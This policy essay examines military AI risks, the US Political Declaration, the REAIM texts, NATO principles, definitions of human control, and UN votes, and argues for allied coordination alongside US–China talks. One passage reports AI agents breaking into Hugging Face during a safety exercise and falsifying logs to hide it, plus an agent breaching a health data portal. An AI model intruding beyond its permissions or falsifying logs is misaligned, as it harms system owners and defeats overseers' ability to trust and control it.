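# Allied Coordination on Military AI Risks Alongside US–China Talks

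## Military AI risks and the case for two sets of talks

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from sorting intelligence and planning supplies to guiding weapons. The United States and China lead the world in developing it and have discussed its dangers on and off since 2023. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must take part in major military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Meanwhile, the United States has worked with allies and larger groups of states on common rules of conduct.

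Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, think the United States has to hold talks with its allies as well as with China. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Hass and Kahl (2024) wrote that even while Washington talks to Beijing it will need to "pursue parallel efforts with allies and partners" to widen support for the American vision and settle shared principles for managing the risks. They give no argument for this claim, which is one sentence in an essay about official US–China talks on AI, then a few weeks away. Talks with allies might also widen support for an American vision that does nothing to calm Beijing, and some principles might need China's agreement far more than any ally's. Whether Washington needs talks with allies as well depends first on what can go wrong and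 for whom.

### What armed forces do with AI

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions, such as targets, to a human commander. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) gives the example of Israel's Lavender, which generated lists of people to strike in Gaza. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher, observed in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that in many systems nominally under human control, the person's role is reduced to formal approval.

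In cyber operations, AI searches networks for weaknesses, attacks through them, or defends against intruders automatically. AI could also be used in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which governments order, use or hold back nuclear weapons. Few people propose giving AI the launch decision, and it is likelier to be used first in supporting tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) cites planning operations and predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and AI could also help with early warning of an attack. Qi Haotian, writing in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, argues that "controlling the button" is therefore too narrow a way to think about the problem, because AI enters at many points in a long chain of people and machines. Su and Chernavski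 (2025) found in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no dedicated rules cover that chain.

### Four things that can go wrong

The simplest risk is malfunction. A drone might misidentify its target, or a missile-defence system might fail to recognise an incoming missile. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traced part of the problem to data, because machine learning needs many examples and some military events are too rare to supply them. AI has improved enormously since 2021, but data on real nuclear attacks is as scarce as it was then. Rivalry adds to the danger, since a government that expects its opponent to field a system first has a reason to cut its own testing short.

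Military AI could escalate a conflict faster than people can follow, even if every system works as its designers intended. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how this might happen. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on its network, the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates, and only afterwards does anyone work out what happened. Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control the battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Language models may add to the risk. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, cites preliminary evidence that they tend to escalate in simulated crises.

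An AI agent could also stray into the network that carries a rival's nuclear orders because it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under a hacker's control. The rival government may have only minutes to decide whether the intrusion was deliberate. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who raises this case, wants only humans to have the authority to start such operations. The worry that an accident could be misread as an attack is no longer purely theoretical, because AI agents have already broken into systems without permission. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither case was military or set two rivals against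 each other, but a government that found falsified logs on its own military network would have trouble believing that the intrusion was innocent.

The last risk is that AI will spread to less careful users. An army might buy autonomous drones it cannot test, or a criminal group might use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. On the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that Washington and Beijing both worry about non-state groups acquiring AI for hacking or biological weapons. He called these global issues and pointed out that states do not have the monopoly on AI that they once had on nuclear technology.

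Only one of these situations is close to being a purely US–China matter, the one in which an AI system interferes with American or Chinese nuclear command and the victim takes it for an attack. The two governments own the systems, their leaders would make the decisions, and a direct line between them is the obvious remedy. The line helps only if both sides answer it, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about the existing military crisis line because Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Other countries still have a stake in this situation. Sun suggests that China and the United States encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle that humans control nuclear weapons.

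The spread of military AI involves third countries by definition. Malfunction and rapid escalation can also start with any country's equipment, and geography makes them hard to confine. CNAS listed the East and South China Seas among the places where drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents. Japan and the Philippines, both US treaty allies, operate in those waters. If an autonomous Japanese vessel rammed a Chinese patrol ship, the alliance could draw the United States into the crisis even if no American had tested the software. An understanding about American and Chinese systems would not cover the Japanese vessel.

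So part of the missing argument holds up, namely that other countries have to be involved at some point. It is harder to determine whether they should be allies, and whether Washington should involve them now or after it has settled something with Beijing. The list of risks is not enough to answer either question.

### Who talks, and what they can promise

On the bilateral track, US and Chinese officials meet alone. On the allied track, the United States works with treaty allies and close partners to agree principles and practices, including on interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to operate together. The multilateral track is open to many states, rivals included, and covers meetings at the United Nations and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, 2024 and 2026. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2025) urged the Trump administration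 to use all three tracks, working with allies on interoperability, leading on global norms, and dealing with China where interests overlap. Hass and Kahl's "allies and partners" covers fewer states than the multilateral track. It suits the case of the Japanese vessel better than the spread of AI to hostile states and criminal groups, which a rule observed only among America's friends would barely affect.

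Track II dialogues, in which experts who do not represent their governments meet in private, run alongside the official talks. Governments value them because they can let an idea circulate there and disown it if it fails. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Joe Biden's National Security Council when military-to-military talks broke down in 2022. She told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that her side used Track II meetings to float ideas for resuming the talks, then took the results into formal negotiations. Edelman acknowledges that Track II participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but argues that they can explore options a ministry would never reach, because officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies.

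Official talks can produce promises of very different strength. A treaty is legally binding and often gives its parties ways to check on one another. A political commitment, such as the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023, is a public promise without legal force. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure. It has no enforcement or verification, and it would leave the balance of AI power between the two countries unchanged. The White House describes it as a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, the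 Trump administration's official term for AI.

Kahl's reply to Sisson gives the best argument for settling for modest measures. Arms control works poorly when inspectors cannot tell military items from civilian ones. The same AI software may sit in both military and civilian networks, and even among plainly military equipment, a drone that runs AI looks much like one that does not. Inspections close enough to tell the difference would expose secrets that neither government wants to share. A hotline avoids this problem because it requires no inspectors. Kahl therefore favours steps such as notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces, agreed procedures for reporting unintended effects, and pledges that a human will authorise any use of weapons when US and Chinese forces meet in peacetime.

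### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Hass and Kahl were participants in one of these Track II efforts when they wrote. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have brought American and Chinese experts together since October 2019, usually in third countries, and by video during the pandemic. The fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, drew more than 40 people, according to CISS (2026). The Chinese team has included two retired senior colonels and, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

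Participants described their methods at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Early on, each team circulated memos on how it thought AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, considered these among the most useful things the teams did. A side that believes its rival is ignorant of the dangers expects the rival to rush, which gives it an excuse to rush too. The memos removed that excuse by showing that both sides had thought about the dangers. The teams also worked through crisis scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, wrote hers so that either country's system could have caused the accident, and at in-person meetings she put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The scenarios each side chose to write also revealed what it feared most.

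Hass and Kahl report that the experts had reached three shared positions by April 2024. First, the use of AI-enabled weapons should respect the law of war, particularly the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians proportionate. Second, such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Third, humans must make, and answer for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The main difficulty with the second position is deciding what counts as "appropriate". The third is much more specific, and Biden and Xi endorsed it that November. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track II talks on military AI, told KPBS that only years of quiet dialogue had made this possible. He was judging his own work, and other pressures on the two leaders may have mattered more. But the timing is consistent with his account, since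 the experts had published the principle seven months before the leaders adopted it.

The teams turned to vocabulary because agreement on words like "control" achieves little if the two sides mean different things by them. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 in common. In September 2023 they still planned a joint glossary (CISS, 2023), but from August 2024 they published two parallel glossaries, each drawing on its own country's official documents where possible. Hass and Kahl explain that the teams wanted to set the two governments' usage side by side rather than settle for a lowest common denominator. Compromise wording would have hidden the differences they were looking for.

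Some of those differences are large. The American glossary (Brookings, 2024) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team follows Beijing in dividing such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it runs without human intervention for the whole mission, nobody can stop it after activation, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human prediction. Taken literally, a ban on unacceptable weapons would still allow almost any weapon that a person can stop after activation.

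The American and Chinese experts also define "meaningful human control" differently. The Americans ask for informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. The Chinese experts note that the phrase is "not an official military term" and take it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. The Chinese definition is more specific and arguably stricter, although the Chinese wording on banned weapons is far looser. The glossaries identify these differences but do not resolve them. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 Jiang was still asking for a shared definition, so that the two countries could not use identical language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

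The dialogue's founders hoped that AI norms would spread the way nuclear norms had. Meserole told the Brookings event that useful nuclear norms had emerged between the two superpowers first and then "percolated out" to other states. On that theory, allies would become involved later, once Washington and Beijing had norms to share. Hass and Kahl later called instead for work with allies to proceed alongside the US–China talks, before anyone knows what the two powers will agree.

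## What the shared principles require

When Hass and Kahl wrote in 2024 that Washington should agree on shared principles with its friends, several sets already existed. NATO had adopted one in 2021, and the United States, in its Political Declaration, and the first REAIM summit had each issued one in 2023. None of them is legally binding and all leave much open to interpretation, so their value depends on their exact wording and on what a defence ministry would have to do differently after signing.

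### The Political Declaration, measure by measure

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long and has ten measures, lettered A to J. They apply to all military AI, which Steene and Jenks (2023) note in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* includes payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, so the commentary is a good guide to what the drafters meant, but it isn't neutral.

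Suppose a ministry wants software that finds enemy vehicles in drone footage and suggests which ones to attack. Under measure H, the ministry should explicitly define the job, such as spotting armoured vehicles in open country by day, and make sure the engineers design for it. Under measure F, the developers should document their methods, data sources and design procedures so that the ministry's own staff can understand and audit them. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that measure F gives no access to anyone outside a country's defence establishment, so neither an ally nor a rival would learn anything from it.

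Measure D calls for "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias, such as mistaking tractors for tanks because the training footage contained few farms. The word "unintended" matters because ministries want some biases. Steene and Jenks give the example of promotion software designed to favour air-defence officers.

Under measure I, testing should be "appropriate and rigorous", cover the defined uses and continue for as long as the software is in service. If the software keeps learning after delivery, the ministry should monitor it to check that critical safety features have not degraded. The definition from measure H matters here because the tests reveal little about how the vehicle-spotter will behave once somebody uses it to look for gunmen in a city.

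Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of any military AI with "high-consequence applications". The American model is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Steene and Jenks note that measure C does not cover use. A minister could therefore approve the vehicle-spotter without ever reviewing how a brigade uses it.

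Use of the software falls mainly under three other measures. Measure B calls for appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep military AI within international law. Legal training and a system for reporting violations would also count. The ministry should also consider how AI might improve the protection of civilians. Measure G requires training for the operators who use the software and the commanders who approve its use. They should know it well enough to judge its suggestions in context and to resist automation bias, the habit of agreeing with a machine by reflex. Measure E requires "relevant personnel" to exercise "appropriate care", a standard that almost any ministry could claim to meet.

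Measure J covers safeguards, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to shut down a system that misbehaves. These safeguards can themselves use AI. Steene and Jenks mention the AI-enabled systems that monitor a space rocket and can destroy it, reacting much faster than people could.

Finally, under measure A, the armed forces are to adopt and implement all of these measures. Endorsing states also promise to make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out, keep talking to one another, and recruit other states. The text sets no deadline or reporting format and provides for no inspections.

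### From twelve points to ten

The United States presented the first version of the declaration on its own in February 2023. It had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems lists in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. By November, when other governments began to endorse the declaration, it had ten.

Some of the changes strengthened it. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, points to the new material on automation bias and protecting civilians. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, adds that developers' methods now had to be transparent to defence staff as well as auditable. Depp regards all the changes as improvements or "exceedingly minor", except for the removal of a clause on nuclear weapons.

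That is too generous. In February, states were supposed to design military AI so that it had the ability to detect unintended consequences and so that people could switch it off. By November this ability had become an example of a safeguard that a state might choose. The February point on care included "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the November one does not. A sentence about applying the practices to exports of military AI also disappeared, although the spread of AI to careless users is one of the main dangers. Meanwhile the word "appropriate" multiplied. It or "appropriately" occurs in four of the twelve February points and in six of the ten November measures, in one case as a replacement for "effective". (Depp thought that the pledge to continue discussions had gone too, but it had only moved to the list of commitments at the end.)

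The biggest loss was the nuclear clause, which committed states to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in a 2022 paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, the clause was the one significant innovation in the February text. Depp explains that many governments willing to sign the rest did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them.

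The deletion did not change American nuclear policy. The Biden administration had committed to keeping a human in the loop in 2022, and the Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But the deleted clause was unusually broad, because "informing" a decision plausibly covers supporting tasks such as early warning and intelligence analysis. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in November 2024 covers only the decision itself.

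Depp suggested raising the clause in the regular talks among the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. These states do not question the legitimacy of their own arsenals. By July 2026 all five, plus India and Pakistan, had made some statement in favour of human control, but the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to implement it.

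### The REAIM texts and NATO's principles

The REAIM summits began as a Dutch and South Korean initiative, and their texts are meant for companies and universities as well as governments. The 2023 Call to Action is the least demanding of the three. Its signatories agreed to continue the global dialogue and invited states to develop national strategies and principles. Kahn found no substantial new measures in it.

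The 2024 Blueprint for Action included, almost word for word, the nuclear clause that the Political Declaration had dropped, and called it "especially crucial". More than 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, so the clause was evidently acceptable to many governments.

REAIM's Pathways to Action, from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, is the most practical of the three. A ministry that followed it would consider assessing legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deploying a system and again as conditions change. It would put personnel through a structured training phase before operational use, and keep audit trails that include a way to report incidents. It might also appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer" to coordinate the work. Pathways to Action also warns, in one paragraph, that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might outpace the methods for checking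 that systems are safe.

The Pathways also address the danger that rivals misread each other, which the Political Declaration barely touches. They recommend that states voluntarily share information on their policies and on how they conduct legal reviews, hold joint table-top exercises, explore visits to one another's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Almost every item has an escape clause such as "where feasible" or "consistent with national security". The United States and China both declined to endorse the text, but seven months later they agreed to set up their own incident channel.

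NATO's principles are older and shorter. The six are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance adopted them in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. They closely resemble the five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and the Political Declaration drew on both. Steene and Jenks trace measure D to the Pentagon's principle on bias and note that NATO's version is very similar. So in 2023 NATO members endorsed much of what they had already accepted in 2021. Depp complains that talking only to governments that already agree does little more than write down an existing norm.

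| | Political Declaration (November 2023) | Pathways to Action (2026) | NATO principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Trained users make "context-informed judgments" within a responsible human chain of command | Decision-support systems support human judgment without replacing it; the degree of involvement depends on context | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; clear human responsibility |
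| Law | Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews | Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare | Lawfulness is one of the six principles |
| Testing | "Appropriate and rigorous", throughout the life of the system | In proportion to benefits and risks, with certification where appropriate | Testing within well-defined uses |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Information sharing | "Appropriate information" on implementation; talks among endorsing states | Voluntary exchanges on policy and legal reviews, visits, crisis communication | Nothing |

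### Judgment, control and the loop

Governments use three main phrases for what people must do when machines help to apply force. "Human in the loop" is the narrowest. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is in the loop when a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve each attack. Both phrases describe the person's place in the process but do not cover how well the person decides.

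American policy requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the phrase has no formal definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. The standard does not require an operator to control the weapon constantly. A commander might exercise the necessary judgment by deciding where and when to switch it on.

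Governments that want firmer limits use the phrase "meaningful human control." In September 2025, 42 states called for it at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes it as a substantive proposal that would affect what armies buy and how they train. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries showed that the phrase has no agreed definition, and Russia opposes using it in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it.

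Even governments that favour these phrases use them inconsistently. In its doctrine, Britain promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says on a single web page that the first two REAIM summits favoured "appropriate human judgment and control" and that the Blueprint requires "meaningful human control".

A hypothetical case in The Cove illustrates the differences. An ally's AI recommends a target to an Australian commander with a confidence of 0.94, after the ally's intelligence staff have studied the target for sixteen hours. The commander has ninety seconds to approve the strike, including thirty for the legal officer's review, and has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. Some approvals may take far less time. In 2024 +972 Magazine, drawing on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence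 officers, reported that personnel approved recommendations from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

In both cases a person approves each target, so someone is in the loop, though one could object that the machine did the selecting. The American standard is harder to apply. The Pentagon's directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for extending the directive to software that commands weapons and directs force, but even that might not cover a program that only advises. If the standard applies, ninety seconds could be enough for a commander who knows the tool's weak points and has sixteen hours of human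 work to rely on, but twenty seconds for a name on a long list would be very hard to defend.

A commander with twenty seconds could not exercise meaningful human control as the American experts in that dialogue define it, because nobody could gather enough information in that time to judge whether the attack is lawful. The Chinese experts' definition is easier to satisfy on paper, since the commander could claim to have verified the target by glancing at the machine's own evidence. More time might not solve the problem. The defence analyst Peter Layton, cited in The Cove, argues that such systems favour what they can quantify and encourage their users to act, so people start to think like the machine.

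The second case is a warship with a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Once the captain switches it to automatic, it detects, selects and fires on targets by itself. A sailor is "on the loop", ready to stop it, but nobody is "in the loop" to approve each shot. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, so waiting for approval might well make the gun fire too late.

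The gun can still meet the American standard if the captain understands what it will shoot at and knows that no friendly or civilian aircraft are near. Most versions of meaningful human control would probably allow it for the same reason. The Chinese experts' version would not, since nobody verifies the target or approves the shot. But the gun would not be among the weapons those experts call unacceptable, because the crew can turn it off. If the ship sails under a busy flight path with the gun still on automatic, the gun could fail all three tests.

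So the hurried commander passes the loop test and the gun fails it, which seems roughly the wrong way round. The test suits nuclear weapons better, because governments want a person to make that one momentous decision and nobody needs a launch to be automatic. The other two phrases can give more sensible answers, but mostly because they leave the answer to whoever applies them. The REAIM Pathways at least list what to consider: the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue.

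### Whether vague rules can restrain anyone

Critics attacked the Political Declaration as soon as it appeared. Gizmodo covered it under the headline *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023). Ousman Noor of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said it would undermine efforts to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons and called it the most backward position any state had taken in years.

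The first complaint has become stronger since. A government can comply with most of these measures without changing anything, because it decides for itself what is appropriate. Legal review shows how loose the terms are. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth signed a memo saying lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Ten days may be plenty for a simple jammer but far too short for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Measure B would permit a ten-day review of either, since it sets no standard for how thorough a review must be.

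A Senate committee's draft defence bill would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Pentagon policy into a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not explain what that judgment would look like, so the phrase would remain vague even as law.

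A government can also change what the shared principles mean while keeping their wording. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy has a section "clarifying" responsible AI, in which the Pentagon rejects "utopian idealism" and bars models with ideological "tuning". In June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and allies if it compressed testing or left commanders less room for judgment. Other governments that had modelled their practice on the directive would have no say in the revision.

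Defenders of the principles do not claim that the texts are enforceable. Kahn treats the Political Declaration as a confidence-building measure that helps by clarifying what governments intend and encouraging them to field systems that are less likely to fail. On this view, the effects of such measures add up, so no single measure has to achieve much.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons offers some evidence that procedures can restrain an armed force. The directive never banned these weapons, but some Pentagon leaders saw its extra review process as a bureaucratic barrier in practice to developing them, according to Lawfare. The paperwork and the need for senior approval apparently discouraged projects that no rule forbade. The Pentagon regarded this as confusion and revised the directive in 2023, partly to clear it up. Breaking Defense found that the new version added a flowchart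 and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

The directive also had a chain of command behind it, which an international declaration lacks. The principles are therefore likely to restrain anyone only where a ministry turns them into orders, as measure A requires. The Cove proposes two procedures that such orders could contain. In the first, an operator would read out the AI's recommendation, its confidence, the model's name and any doubts about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item before approving a strike. In the second, another person would also have to approve any strike whose expected civilian harm exceeded a certain threshold. The journal proposed these because Australia's own military AI policy, published in March 2026, sets out principles without an operating standard. An inspector could check whether a unit had followed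 either procedure, but not whether it had taken "appropriate care".

### What the Global Commission wanted

The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body attached to the summits, published its recommendations in September 2025, five months before governments met in Coruña. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compared them with the Pathways to Action. Two of the five core recommendations made it into the text, and governments had largely accepted both already. One was to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and the other to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life.

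The other three would have created something new. The commission wanted a centralised network of experts to spread knowledge, especially to countries that lack it. The Pathways come fairly close, with regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, but leave out the central body. They also omit the permanent mechanism for dialogue that the commission wanted. RSIS attributes both omissions to the cost of sustaining new institutions. Governments left A Coruña without even settling whether there would be another summit.

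The last missing recommendation was a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons, which is a retreat from the 2024 Blueprint. RSIS thinks that nuclear-armed states will not accept conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and notes that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. In 2023 the resistance came instead from governments that did not want to legitimise the weapons by regulating them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have themselves declared that humans will stay in control, but so far they have not been willing to sign a treaty that would bind them to this.

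## Which governments support the principles, and where Washington parted from its allies

Signatures show which governments want to be associated with the principles, but they are poor evidence of how armed forces behave, because signing one of these texts commits a government to little. The number of governments supporting the Political Declaration stopped growing in early 2024, and the number supporting the REAIM texts fell in 2026, when the United States for the first time declined to sign. At the United Nations, Washington has moved from voting with its allies on military AI to voting against nearly all of them.

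### The Political Declaration since 2023

Countries joined the declaration quickly at first. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post in November 2023 that 45 had joined, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 later that month, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gave a count of 54 by March. More than two years later, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) counted 54 countries besides the United States. The declaration therefore gained at most one supporter in that time, and only if the 2024 figure included the United States.

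In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 people from 60 countries for two days, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. It is unclear whether these groups still meet. Whether they do matters more than the flat number of endorsements, because without reporting requirements, regular meetings were the obvious way for signatories to find out what the others were doing. CNAS nevertheless treats the principles as current American policy and suggested in May that Trump and Xi could refresh them together.

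### The missing signatures in A Coruña

The REAIM summits began with wider support but later lost some of it. According to RSIS, more than 50 states endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, including both the United States and China, and more than 60 endorsed the 2024 Blueprint, including the United States but not China. RSIS's account of 2023 conflicts with a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which says China endorsed neither text. In February 2026 neither power signed the Pathways to Action. According to the Reuters report, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it.

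The drop from 60 endorsers at REAIM's second summit to 35 at its third exaggerates the loss of support, because some governments signed late. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks after the third summit, and an undated list on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page has 45. Even with 45, REAIM lost at least a quarter of its support between the two summits.

The Spanish list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The eight missing are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Washington's allies in Asia and the Pacific were more united. Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia endorsed the text, and only Thailand did not. These 28 allies make up well over half of the endorsers. The rest include Kenya, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine and nuclear-armed Pakistan.

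Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about the future of the relationship, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions European fears in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. The delegates' explanation is plausible for Poland and the Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection and had little to gain by signing a text that Washington had refused. But Reuters did not name the governments that hesitated, so nobody can check the explanation against the list.

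Other explanations are at least as good. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to observe them. That fear is strongest near Russia. Poland and the three Baltic states have all started to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*), and Poland spoke of its need for a "credible defense posture". Finland is also leaving the mine treaty, but it endorsed the Pathways, as did Norway. Both countries border Russia, so proximity evidently does not determine whether a government endorses them.

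Some observers blamed the drop on competition from the United Nations, where talks on military AI began in 2024. RSIS calls this misleading, because REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, also sponsored the UN resolutions and meant the two processes to complement each other. A small foreign ministry could still have decided that one set of talks was enough, whatever the sponsors intended.

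### Outvoted at the United Nations

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms the results in December. These resolutions are not binding. The 2025 results below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2026 result from AFP's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*.

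| Date and subject | For–against–abstaining | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, military AI | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| December 2025, AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 44 states, including China, India and Pakistan |
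| December 2025, autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| October 2026, autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Nine states, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia |

The vote on military AI was the clearest break. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. The main addition in 2025 was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva. The secretariat estimated the cost at about $78,000, according to an automatically generated record, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors wanted to proceed step by step and had no fixed endpoint.

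In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said the resolution risked starting a process towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American forces. It called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for delivery ten days before the committee voted, had already rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern AI globally. A three-day discussion is far from central control, so the American argument works only as a warning about what might come later.

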